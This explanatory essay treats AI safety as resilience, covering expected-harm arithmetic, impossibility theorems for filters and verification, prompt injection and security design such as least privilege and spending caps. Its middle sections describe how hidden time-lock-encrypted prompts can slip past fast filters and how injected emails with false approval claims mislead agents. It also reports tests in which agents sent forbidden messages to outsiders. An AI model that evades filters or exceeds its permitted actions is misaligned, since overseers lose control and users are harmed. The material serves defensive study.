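# Safety as resilience: limiting harm, releasing in stages and stepping back when systems cannot be made fully safe

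## What it means to treat safety as resilience

Treating safety as resilience means assuming that some failures will get past any precautions. Precautions still matter, but people also need ways to keep each failure small, detect it early and repair it. Ecologists, disaster planners and computer security engineers have developed versions of this idea over the past half century. It suits artificial intelligence because nobody can show that a general-purpose AI system is fully safe. A developer who takes this approach considers how often a system will fail, how long each failure will last and how much harm it will do.

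### Safety and security as matters of degree

Safety engineers commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as the dominant definition in industry, though not the only one. Eliminating a risk completely is often impossible or impractical, so someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and the answer varies with the industry and the application. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, sets its threshold for factory discharges at one additional death in a million over a lifetime of exposure. Aaron Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, trace that figure to an earlier search by the Food and Drug Administration for a number that was essentially zero.

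Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and security is that same freedom under deliberate attack. Attackers look for the weakest point in a system's defenses, and those who fail can usually try again. The failure rate that a developer measures in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate under attack. Security also comes in degrees, because defenders can make an attack slower, more expensive or less likely to work, but some chance of success remains. Residual risk is the risk, from accident or attack, that remains once all the chosen safeguards are in place.

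Both are properties of a system in a particular use. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the software engineer Jeffrey Snover argues that asking whether a hard disk is safe makes no sense until we know what the disk is for. If it holds the only copy of a hospital's patient records, the system is unsafe. If the same disk is part of an array that copies its data across three data centres with automatic failover, the system is safer, provided the data centres are far enough apart that one hurricane can't destroy them all. Snover applies the same argument to an AI model. In an application that can only output "hot dog" or "not hot dog", a mistake hurts nobody. If the identical model recommends diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no physician checking it, a mistake can be serious.

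Snover goes a bit far in concluding that calling a model safe or unsafe is a category error. How often a model errs on a given task depends heavily on the model, and that error rate limits what anyone can build around it. The hot dog example is also convincing largely because the output channel has only two possible values. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running programs or sending messages, has a far wider range of outputs, which makes them harder to restrict. Snover is still right that nobody can estimate the harm from a failure without knowing what the system has access to and who relies on it.

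### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky brought resilience into the study of risk with his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), which opposed what he saw as an obsession with prevention. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with unforeseen dangers once they have appeared. His *Anticipation Versus Resilience* illustrates the contrast with medicines. Banning the sale of certain drugs is an anticipatory measure, while a biomedical industry that can create drugs for diseases nobody has yet seen is a resilient device.

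Anticipation requires knowing what will happen, when, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Wildavsky and his co-author consider these requirements "often impossibly" large. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it depends on general resources, such as organisational capacity, wealth, knowledge and communication, that people can use on problems they did not foresee. Somebody has to build these up beforehand, so resilience in this sense takes preparation rather than just waiting to see what happens.

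The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a long review of Wildavsky's book and several others, lays out the three principles behind the argument:

- Uncertainty: nobody can ever be certain of the consequences of a choice.
- Connectedness: safety and harm come mixed together in the same acts and objects, so a measure that removes a danger may remove a protection with it.
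- Sacrifice: a whole stays stable only if its parts face risks and adapt.

Wildavsky argues for trial and error, judged by net benefit. He opposes what he calls "trial without error", where regulators hold back a trial until they know that it will do no harm. He makes an exception when people can predict a change well and also know what to do about it, in which case he considers anticipation the better strategy. If only one of these conditions holds, he still leans towards resilience.

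Wildavsky made a further exception in an earlier paper with Weiner, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978). They thought that if the world were so precarious that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Irreversible harm is the most serious objection to relying on resilience for AI.

### The root in ecology

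Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, traces the use of resilience as a standard for critical systems to *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, a 1973 article by the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling. Holling separated two properties that earlier work had treated as one. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still persist.

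Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It is very rare for decades at a time, but if a run of dry years comes when the forest is full of mature fir, its numbers explode and it destroys much of the fir. This has happened six times since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks the fir crowds out spruce and birch, and the outbreaks let them grow back. The forest lasts because it fluctuates violently, so in Holling's terms it has low stability and very high resilience.

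The annual catch of trout in Lake Michigan stayed around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years and then collapsed. By the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The apparent trigger was the sea lamprey, an invading predator that was still scarce at the time. Holling thinks that fishing had already worn away the population's capacity to absorb a shock, so something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not. Four decades of good catches had shown no obvious sign of trouble, which suggests to anyone who runs a technical system that a long run without incident is weak evidence of resilience.

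Holling also illustrates the difference between stability and resilience with a bowl that has a slice cut out of one side. The system's state moves around inside the bowl. Stability comes from steep walls, which return the state to the bottom quickly. Resilience depends on how large the safe area is and how high the lowest point of the gap lies, because a system that passes through the gap cannot return. One experiment he cites suggests a way to keep a system inside the bowl. Predatory mites and their prey, kept in small enclosures, went through ever larger population swings when they could move freely. When the experimenters put up barriers that slowed movement between patches, both species persisted, because survivors elsewhere could resettle a patch after a local extinction.

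Later writers have used the word more loosely. Wildavsky's phrase, "learning to bounce back", sounds closer to what Holling called stability. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), in *The Rise of Resilience*, found that disaster researchers associate resilience with speedy recovery after a shock, while researchers who study organisations associate it with timely adaptation beforehand. Scholars also disagree about whether the word should cover only rare catastrophes, and about whether a resilient system returns to its old state, to a working state or to a better one. Boin and colleagues define resilience broadly, as a social system's capacity to adapt to and recover from disturbances outside the range it regards as normal. They also admit that it is hard to tell a resilient system from a lucky one. Computer security has its own version, which the US standards institute NIST calls cyber resiliency.

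### Objections to Wildavsky's case

A forest can lose its firs and persist, but people who suffer from others' errors may take little comfort in the overall benefit to society. Wildavsky denied that his rule of sacrifice requires particular individuals to give up life or limb. Short objects that the theory adds up benefits and harms across a whole society and gives too little weight to who receives which.

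Short also doubts one of Wildavsky's central inferences. Wildavsky reasoned that because society has become safer while introducing new hazards, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that people discovered many of these "new" hazards through scientific study and better monitoring, and that governments deserve some of the credit for the monitoring. Looking for hazards in this way is a form of anticipation. Since society has used both anticipation and resilience, it is hard to show from the historical record that either one was responsible for the gains in safety.

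The argument has already entered AI policy. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, used Wildavsky's three principles to criticise SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. It concluded that open-source AI must be a cornerstone of any safety strategy, because parts of a system have to face risks. But as Short notes, dividing a risk among many parts helps only as long as the parts fail independently. Thousands of products that run on one AI model may share one flaw, so the rule of sacrifice doesn't support the post's conclusion unless someone shows that the failures stay local.

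A developer can use both strategies. *Position*, a paper by Sun, Wang and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes AI systems that combine resistance to known threats with resilience to unforeseen ones. The developer still has to decide where additional effort should go, and a little arithmetic helps with that decision.

### A formula for expected harm

Over some period, say a month, the harm to expect from a system is:

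expected harm = N × p × L

Here N is the number of uses or attempted attacks, p is the chance that any one of them goes wrong, and L is the average loss per failure. The loss in turn depends on time:

L = D + r × (time to detect + time to contain)

D is the immediate irreversible damage, and r is the further damage per hour while the failure continues. Time to detect runs from the start of the failure to its discovery, and time to contain runs from discovery until further damage stops.

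A hypothetical company uses an AI system to handle 1,000 orders a month, and one in a hundred goes wrong. Each of these ten failures does $20,000 of damage immediately and another $5,000 an hour until staff notice and stop it, which takes 20 hours. Each failure therefore costs $20,000 + (20 × $5,000) = $120,000, so the company should expect to lose $1.2 million a month.

If better testing halves p, the expected monthly loss falls to $0.6 million. If p stays the same but staff cut the response time from 20 hours to 2, each failure costs $30,000 and the monthly loss falls to $0.3 million. Even an instant response could not bring the loss below $0.2 million, because the immediate damage, D, is still $20,000 for each of the ten failures.

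The faster response does better in this comparison because it cuts time tenfold, while the alternative only halves p. Halving the time instead, to 10 hours, would leave a loss of $0.7 million, which is worse than halving p. In general, a given percentage cut in p does at least as much good as the same percentage cut in time, because p also multiplies D. The case for resilience therefore rests on the practical claim that defenders can often cut the duration of a failure by a large factor when they cannot do the same for its frequency. This case weakens as D grows. With D at $200,000 and everything else unchanged, the company starts with a loss of $3 million a month. The two-hour response reduces that only to $2.1 million, while halving p reduces it to $1.5 million.

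The parts of the approach act on different terms:

| Part of the approach | Term it acts on |
|---|---|
| Prevention before release, such as testing and training (anticipation) | lowers p |
| Limits on what a system can reach or do | lower D and r |
| Monitoring and detection | shorten time to detect |
| Prepared ways to restrict, roll back or withdraw a system | shorten time to contain; a restriction or withdrawal also lowers N |
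| Release in stages | keeps N small while p is uncertain, and lets developers lower p before N grows |
| Preparation by institutions and people outside the system | lowers D and r, partly by making damage repairable |

The formula simplifies in ways that matter. Snover points out that a hard disk comes with a specification sheet that gives its error rates, while AI models come with "categories of concern", so p is often a guess. It also changes during an attack, because attackers adapt. Damage that spreads from one machine to another will not stay at a constant r per hour. A sum in dollars also doesn't show who bears the harm, as Short complained. Fearnley and Habli show that in discussions of AI the meaning of "safety" has widened from health, property and the environment to systemic injustice and existential risk, which are hard to price.

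Resilience also depends on whether failures happen together. In the example, ten separate failures a month cost $1.2 million. Suppose instead that all 1,000 orders share one flaw, with a 1% chance each month that it makes them all fail at once. The expected harm is still $1.2 million a month, but when the orders do fail, the loss is $120 million. A company that could pay $1.2 million every month might not survive that loss.

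## Why full safety cannot be shown for general-purpose AI

The expected harm from a system depends on p, the chance that any one use or attack makes the system fail. If a developer could prove that p is zero, nobody would need detection, rollback or repair. Nobody has such a proof for a general-purpose AI system, and several theorems show that certain kinds of proof or safeguard cannot exist. Most of these theorems cover less than their papers' titles suggest. Some apply to every computer program, while others apply only to fast filters, or to agents that cannot check what they read. None shows that every AI system must fail, and none gives a value for p.

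### No checker works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953 to other properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no general procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has that property.

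Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program is safe, in the sense that it never deletes a user's files. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P in isolation, where P can't touch the files, and then deletes the files if P stops. The new program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that no general method can do this, so the perfect checker can't exist.

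Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, used similar reasoning in the 1980s to prove that no program can detect every virus without error. A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the answer is "not a virus", so either answer would be wrong.

Antivirus software still catches many viruses, though it misses some and flags some harmless programs. Cohen's proof rules out only a detector that makes neither kind of mistake.

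Rice's theorem applies to AI less directly than people sometimes claim, because it assumes programs with unlimited memory. A language model that reads a limited prompt and writes a limited answer is a finite machine, so in principle someone could test every input. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The theorem applies more directly to an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because anyone who wants to approve all of those programs in advance faces the problem of deciding what arbitrary programs will do.

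The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent engineers from proving a particular program safe, especially one written with the proof in mind.

### Filters that run faster than the model

Developers often put filters around a language model. A prompt filter blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, and an output filter blocks dangerous answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that filters of this kind can't come with a general guarantee. For prompt filters they assume that:

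- the model is untrusted, and some prompts make it produce harmful output;
- there are many different innocent prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through;
- the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no full access to the model's internals;
- time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic device that someone can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computing. Ball and colleagues use the version proposed by Ronald Rivest and colleagues. A toy example starts with the number 3 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 35 each time, which gives 11. Anyone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can take a shortcut by multiplying 5 − 1 by 7 − 1 to get 24, then dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by 24 to get a remainder of 16. They then calculate 3^16, which also leaves 11 after division by 35.

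The shortcut saves little work when there are only ten squarings. But suppose the puzzle requires a trillion squarings and uses a number too large for anyone to factor instead of 35. The puzzle's maker chose the factors, so they can still find the answer quickly. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

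The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. A text generator uses random bits to choose its words. Ball and colleagues construct a way of generating text that also works in reverse, so the random bits can be recovered from the finished text.
2. An attacker uses an encrypted harmful request in place of the random bits. Well-encrypted messages look random, so the text looks like any other innocent prompt.
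3. The answer to a time-lock puzzle serves as the encryption key.
4. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. The filter would have to do the same work to notice anything unusual, and it doesn't have the time.

So for any such source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no sufficiently fast filter can screen out. The proof shows only that such a model exists, and the one it uses is designed to look for hidden messages. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that seemed artificial in theory have turned up in practice before. In 2016, for example, a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case let an attacker steal over $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

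A developer could also avoid the theorem's limit by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that somebody would then have to make sure the filter is trustworthy, and that if it is, people might as well use it instead of the model.

Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters is stronger in one way, since it holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But it relies on an odd notion of harm. The harmful content is hidden behind a puzzle that would take any feasible computer far too long to solve, so a human criminal couldn't read it either. Only "nature", which the proof treats as an all-powerful judge, can tell that the output is harmful. They also give a more ordinary example, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A reviewer might approve that plan and find the problem only after somebody carries it out. This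 is a good reason to prepare to repair harm, though the example does not depend on the cryptography.

Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that nobody can build a fast external filter that is guaranteed to work on every model. This matters most to a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. The paper also concludes that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, which is a broader claim than the theorems support.

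Some filters rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a rewriting filter, or wrapper, cannot have all three of these properties:

- continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged;
- completeness: every prompt is safe after the rewrite.

Suppose every prompt has a risk score from 0 to 1, and a prompt is safe if it scores below 0.5. The wrapper leaves prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If these prompts get closer and closer to one that scores exactly 0.5, a continuous wrapper must leave that prompt unchanged too, even though it isn't safe. Bhatt and colleagues also show that if risk rises steeply enough near the boundary, some prompts clearly over the threshold stay over it after passing through the wrapper.

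The theorem requires a "connected" space of prompts, in which the safe and unsafe regions meet without a gap. Actual prompts are separate strings of text, so Bhatt and colleagues have to assume a continuous space that fills the gaps between them. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, where a complete wrapper has to turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a flaw, since a filter can be designed to replace every dangerous prompt with the same harmless one.

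Bhatt and colleagues state that their result doesn't cover safety training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters, human review, or filters that simply reject a prompt. Filters commonly reject prompts, so the theorem doesn't cover many real defenses. They checked about 360 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This makes a logical error unlikely, but Lean can't check whether real prompts satisfy the assumptions.

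### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for an attacker instead of its user. Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for giving instructions to a database. If a carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL instruction, a malicious visitor can type text that the database runs as a command.

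Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the developer writes the instruction beforehand and passes the visitor's text separately, as a value, so the database never treats that text as part of the instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models have no equivalent. A model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted content as one sequence of text and predicts the next token. Nothing in that process enforces a boundary between data and instructions. Developers can mark which text is data, or train the model to prioritise real instructions, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

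David C concludes there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He recommends designing systems to limit what a successful attack can do. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites came to depend on unprotected databases. He worries that the same thing will happen with prompt injection as companies add generative AI to most of their applications.

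This is an engineer's argument, and he hedges it appropriately. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn a similar argument into a theorem. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a word like "write" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or an attacker. Pant and colleagues use a standard formula for the lowest possible error when guessing which of two equally likely sources something came from:

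lowest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the two sources look, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If TV is 0.98, even the best guesser is wrong 1% of the time. The error is zero only when TV is 1.

Pant and colleagues prove that the overlap exists for single tokens in isolation. But a model also uses each token's position and context, and by the later stages of processing it may represent the same word quite differently in an instruction and in an email. For those stages, they assume that some overlap remains. That assumption is plausible, but much of the argument depends on it, and it doesn't establish whether the error is 10% or one in a billion. Their theorem also excludes systems in which software outside the model decides which actions to allow. The theorem deserves less weight than Rice's or Cohen's proofs, which specialists have had decades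 to examine.

### When a safe case and an attack look the same

Even an agent that could separate data from instructions perfectly would still have to decide what to believe. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the statement is true and refuse if an attacker made it up. An agent that ignores every such statement will refuse genuine requests.

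Suppose the agent has exactly the same information in both situations. It must then pay with the same probability, q, in both. It wrongly pays the false request with probability q and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − q. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Making the agent more cautious lowers the first error rate and raises the second by the same amount.

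The mathematics is almost trivial, so the theorem's importance depends on whether such indistinguishable pairs exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove such pairs exist in every deployment. They have some evidence that the text of an email is often not enough to tell the two cases apart. They made 4,200 pairs of emails in which the two versions differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. Two of Meta's tools for detecting prompt injection, which saw only the emails, did about as well as guessing at telling the versions apart.

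The agent can remove the problem by checking the claim of approval against something the attacker doesn't control. It could ask its user, look for a cryptographic signature, or look up the approval in the company's records. Suppose the company receives 1,000 refund requests for $500 each, and ten are false. It loses $5,000 if it pays them all, and 990 people go without their money if it refuses them all. If the records are reliable and each lookup costs $1, the company can avoid both errors for $1,000.

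Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of situations, while each method of checking covers only some of them. They are probably right about an agent with broad duties and no supervision. Their reply is much weaker for an agent that can do only a few things, all of which its owner can check.

Chatbots face a related problem when they don't know who is asking. Someone who expects a coworker to try to upset them might ask which tactics to look out for, but so might someone who wants to upset a coworker. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether a sufficiently clever AI could find an answer that helps only the honest person. They model this as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Both players know the rules but may not be able to work out their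 own best strategy. The AI can work it out, but both players hear its advice.

They prove that three things can't all be true:

- The AI gives the defender enough help to find her best strategy in every game.
- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't get enough help to find his.
- The AI doesn't know who is receiving its advice.

An attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can see which of his own moves do best against it. He then only has to solve a set of linear equations to find how often to use each one, which is believed to be a much easier kind of problem than finding a best strategy from scratch.

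The conflict may be milder than the theorem suggests, because the theorem requires perfect help in every game. Mattsson and colleagues also describe a game with four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice affects the result in two of them, and only the attacker's does in the other two. Each player wins half the time on average, whether the AI gives no advice or announces the situation every time. If the AI announces the situation only when the defender's choice matters, she wins every time in those two situations and half the time in the others, or 75% overall. So an AI that chooses carefully what to reveal can sometimes help defenders a great deal without helping attackers.

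A company can also drop the condition that the AI doesn't know its users. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users. Some developers already do this by giving only approved organisations early access to their newest models. Vetting helps only to the extent that attackers find it hard or expensive to pass as defenders.

### What the theorems do not show

These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't give a failure rate. A system may be safe even though nobody can prove it, or it may be dangerous far more often than the theorems require. For example, the theorem by Ball and colleagues is compatible with a filter that stops all but one in a million of the attacks people actually attempt, and also with one that stops hardly any.

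Tests of defenses under attack have not been reassuring so far. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses, and attackers who adapted to each defense got past most of them most of the time. Later defenses may do better.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, measured how often language models gave harmful answers as filters were allowed more queries. The rate fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This is weak evidence that more filtering could never bring the rate to zero, because they identified harmful answers mainly by keywords, which may have flagged some harmless text and missed some real harm. The early fall still suggests that more filtering helped.

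Imperfect systems can differ greatly in how often they fail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads that each contained a task the agent was allowed to do and a message to an outsider that it was not allowed to send. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent the forbidden message in 65% of cases. That fell to 12% when the user explicitly said that outside messages needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 34% to zero. Zero failures in 100 cases doesn't prove that the agent will never fail, but a user would still prefer that to 34 failures.

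People can also prove narrow properties completely. seL4 is a kernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because they proved something about one program, which they had designed to be verified. The proof took years, and it depends on the hardware and the compiler (which translates the code for the machine) working correctly. Parameterised queries give another narrow guarantee, that a visitor's text can't become a database command, but they don't stop an authorised employee from deleting the wrong record.

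An AI system can benefit from guarantees of this kind even if nobody can prove anything about the model inside it. If a program controls access to a bank account and has been proven never to allow a payment above $100, no output from the model can produce a larger one. The model might still make a hundred bad payments of $100, so the owner has to choose carefully which property to prove.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

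Some researchers want to extend proofs from narrow components to the behaviour of powerful AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
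- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone will not be enough for systems as dangerous as nuclear plants. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model that is extremely hard to detect without knowing what triggers it. Dalrymple and colleagues point to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

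Their approach also offers a sensible way around Rice's theorem. A regulator can require developers to supply a proof of safety and refuse any system that comes without one, so it doesn't need a checker that can judge every possible program. This would reject some safe systems, which Rice's theorem allows. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is much easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can do it.

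Engineers already use such specifications and proofs for aircraft controllers and for robots that must avoid collisions. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a small step towards extending them to learned systems. His group automatically extracted the method that a neural network had learned for adding numbers, turned it into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He admits that this is a toy example. Addition is unusually easy to specify because everybody agrees on what correct addition means.

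Most of the criticism concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes formally verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

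Writing the specification is also difficult, as Dalrymple and colleagues accept. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, someone has to define harm mathematically. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong at any given step is at most ε. If the verifier has proved that the system is safe according to the model, the system will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million. The real chance of staying safe might be much higher, but the proof wouldn't show it. Someone also has to determine ε, which can't be done with a proof inside the model.

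They also argue that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful because regulators and outside experts can then challenge them. But it may still be impossible to find assumptions accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but auditors also have to understand the model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. The wider that set, the fewer useful actions a system will be able to prove safe.

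A supporter of formal verification who replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* agreed with most of its specific criticisms. He thought the effort was still worthwhile because AI systems would become better at mathematics and attackers would become more powerful. Better automated mathematics would help with finding proofs, but it would help less with discovering which molecules are toxic or deciding what counts as harm.

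The critics have a stronger case than the supporters about general-purpose systems, but not about components or settings that people can describe precisely, where the supporters are more convincing. The two sides disagree less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs alongside testing and other layers of defense, and they expect partial successes, such as verified remote shutdown switches, to be useful even if the larger programme fails. They also recommend monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is wrong. A self-driving car can't safely switch off its controller on the road, so they would give it a trustworthy backup system that can bring it to a safe state.

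## How security design limits the damage of a breach

Security engineers apply the principle behind a fixed payment limit to whole computer networks. They assume that somebody will get in, and they design the system so that an intruder can achieve as little as possible. This is harm limitation, which lowers D (the immediate damage) and r (the further damage per hour) in the formula for expected harm.

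### Planning for an intruder who stays

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), NIST's guide to cyber resiliency, assumes that an adversary will breach an organisation's defenses and establish a long-term presence. This adversary has considerable skill and resources, pursues the same target for a long time and adapts to the defenders' actions. Such an attacker can go unnoticed for months or years, or never be found.

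The guide sets four goals:

- Anticipate: stay prepared for trouble, for example by planning what to do if an attacker has compromised a supplier.
- Withstand: keep essential functions running during an attack.
- Recover: restore functions during and after the attack.
- Adapt: change the system or the way people work as technology and threats change.

"Anticipate" is broader here than in Wildavsky's work. It covers prevention, but also the contingency planning that he would have counted as resilience.

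An organisation can withstand an attack without detecting it, as when a hospital's patient records stay available while malicious software runs unnoticed on its office computers. Recovery is harder, because staff have to decide how far to trust the systems they have just restored. Ross and colleagues warn that an attacker may use the confusion during recovery to get back in.

They list fourteen techniques for reaching these goals, and four of them are especially relevant to limiting damage.

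Segmentation divides a system into parts based on how critical and trustworthy they are, and restricts what can pass between them. This shrinks the blast radius, which is everything one compromised component could damage. The barriers in the mite experiment that Holling cited had a similar effect.

Non-persistence means keeping services, connections and data only for as long as somebody needs them. For example, a company might rebuild a server from a clean copy every night at midnight. An attacker who got in at noon would lose access at midnight and have to break in again. Rebuilding the server doesn't recover anything already stolen, and if the clean copy has the same flaw, the attacker may soon get back in.

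Redundancy means keeping several protected copies of whatever is critical. It helps against destruction but not against theft, since every extra copy is another thing to steal. Ross and colleagues also warn that the copies may share a vulnerability. When the NotPetya malware hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, the company had about 150 servers that controlled access to its network, each able to back up the others. According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired*, the malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had accidentally segmented from the rest of the network.

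Privilege restriction limits what each person or program may do. Its best-known form, least privilege, gives each component only the access its task requires. A company can also require two people to approve a critical action. These rules limit mistakes as well as attacks.

Most of these techniques work even if nobody detects the intruder. A barrier between two parts of a network stays in place, a server is still rebuilt every night, and an account with no payroll access still has none when a thief uses it. Some versions of them do depend on detection, because staff can't cut off an infected part of the network or remove an account's privileges until they suspect a problem.

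### Zero trust and least privilege

Many older company networks relied on a guarded perimeter, which blocked almost all access from outside but let users inside reach a great deal. Zero trust abandons this arrangement. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose et al., 2020) advises organisations to treat their own network as if it were already compromised, so that nobody gets access just for being inside it. Software checks every request for a resource, considering who is asking and from what device, and grants only the access the request needs. This follows a design rule called "assume breach", under which engineers assume that an attacker is already inside or soon will be.

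Suppose an attacker steals a receptionist's password at a company with 200 internal systems. If the network trusts everyone inside it, the attacker may be able to reach most of the 200. Under zero trust, the attacker can reach only the three systems the receptionist uses, perhaps a calendar, a visitor list and an email account. An administrator's password, or control of the software that checks access, would let the attacker reach far more, so a company that adopts zero trust has to protect both especially well.

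Explaining why these measures should reduce losses is easier than measuring how much they do. Ross and colleagues justify the measures mainly by explaining how they work. They also suggest metrics, such as the percentage of components that staff can isolate individually and the time it takes to isolate one. These show whether a limit is in place and how quickly it works, but not how much money it saved. Comparing companies that segment their networks with companies that don't wouldn't show this reliably either, because companies careful enough to segment probably also repair known flaws faster and hire better staff. The effect of a limit is easier to measure for AI agents, because researchers can give an agent the same tasks and attacks with and without the limit and compare the results.

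### Why a cap holds when prevention wears down

Suppose a developer trains an AI agent so well that only 1% of attacks on it succeed. If an attacker makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The attacker therefore has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and will succeed five times on average.

Better training helps, but a patient attacker can undo the improvement. If the developer cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts falls to 39%. An attacker who makes 5,000 attempts brings that chance back to 99.3%.

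A spending limit, by contrast, works as well on the five-hundredth attempt as on the first. If the payment software blocks any refund above $100, five successful attacks cost at most $500. A further daily limit on total refunds can cap the day's loss at $1,000 even if all 500 attempts succeed, which could otherwise cost $50,000.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The same message sent 500 times to the same model may work nearly every time or not at all, and an attacker who learns from failures will do better on later attempts. The true chance of success could therefore be above or well below 99.3%. The company doesn't need to know which, because it can't lose more than $1,000 a day in refunds either way.

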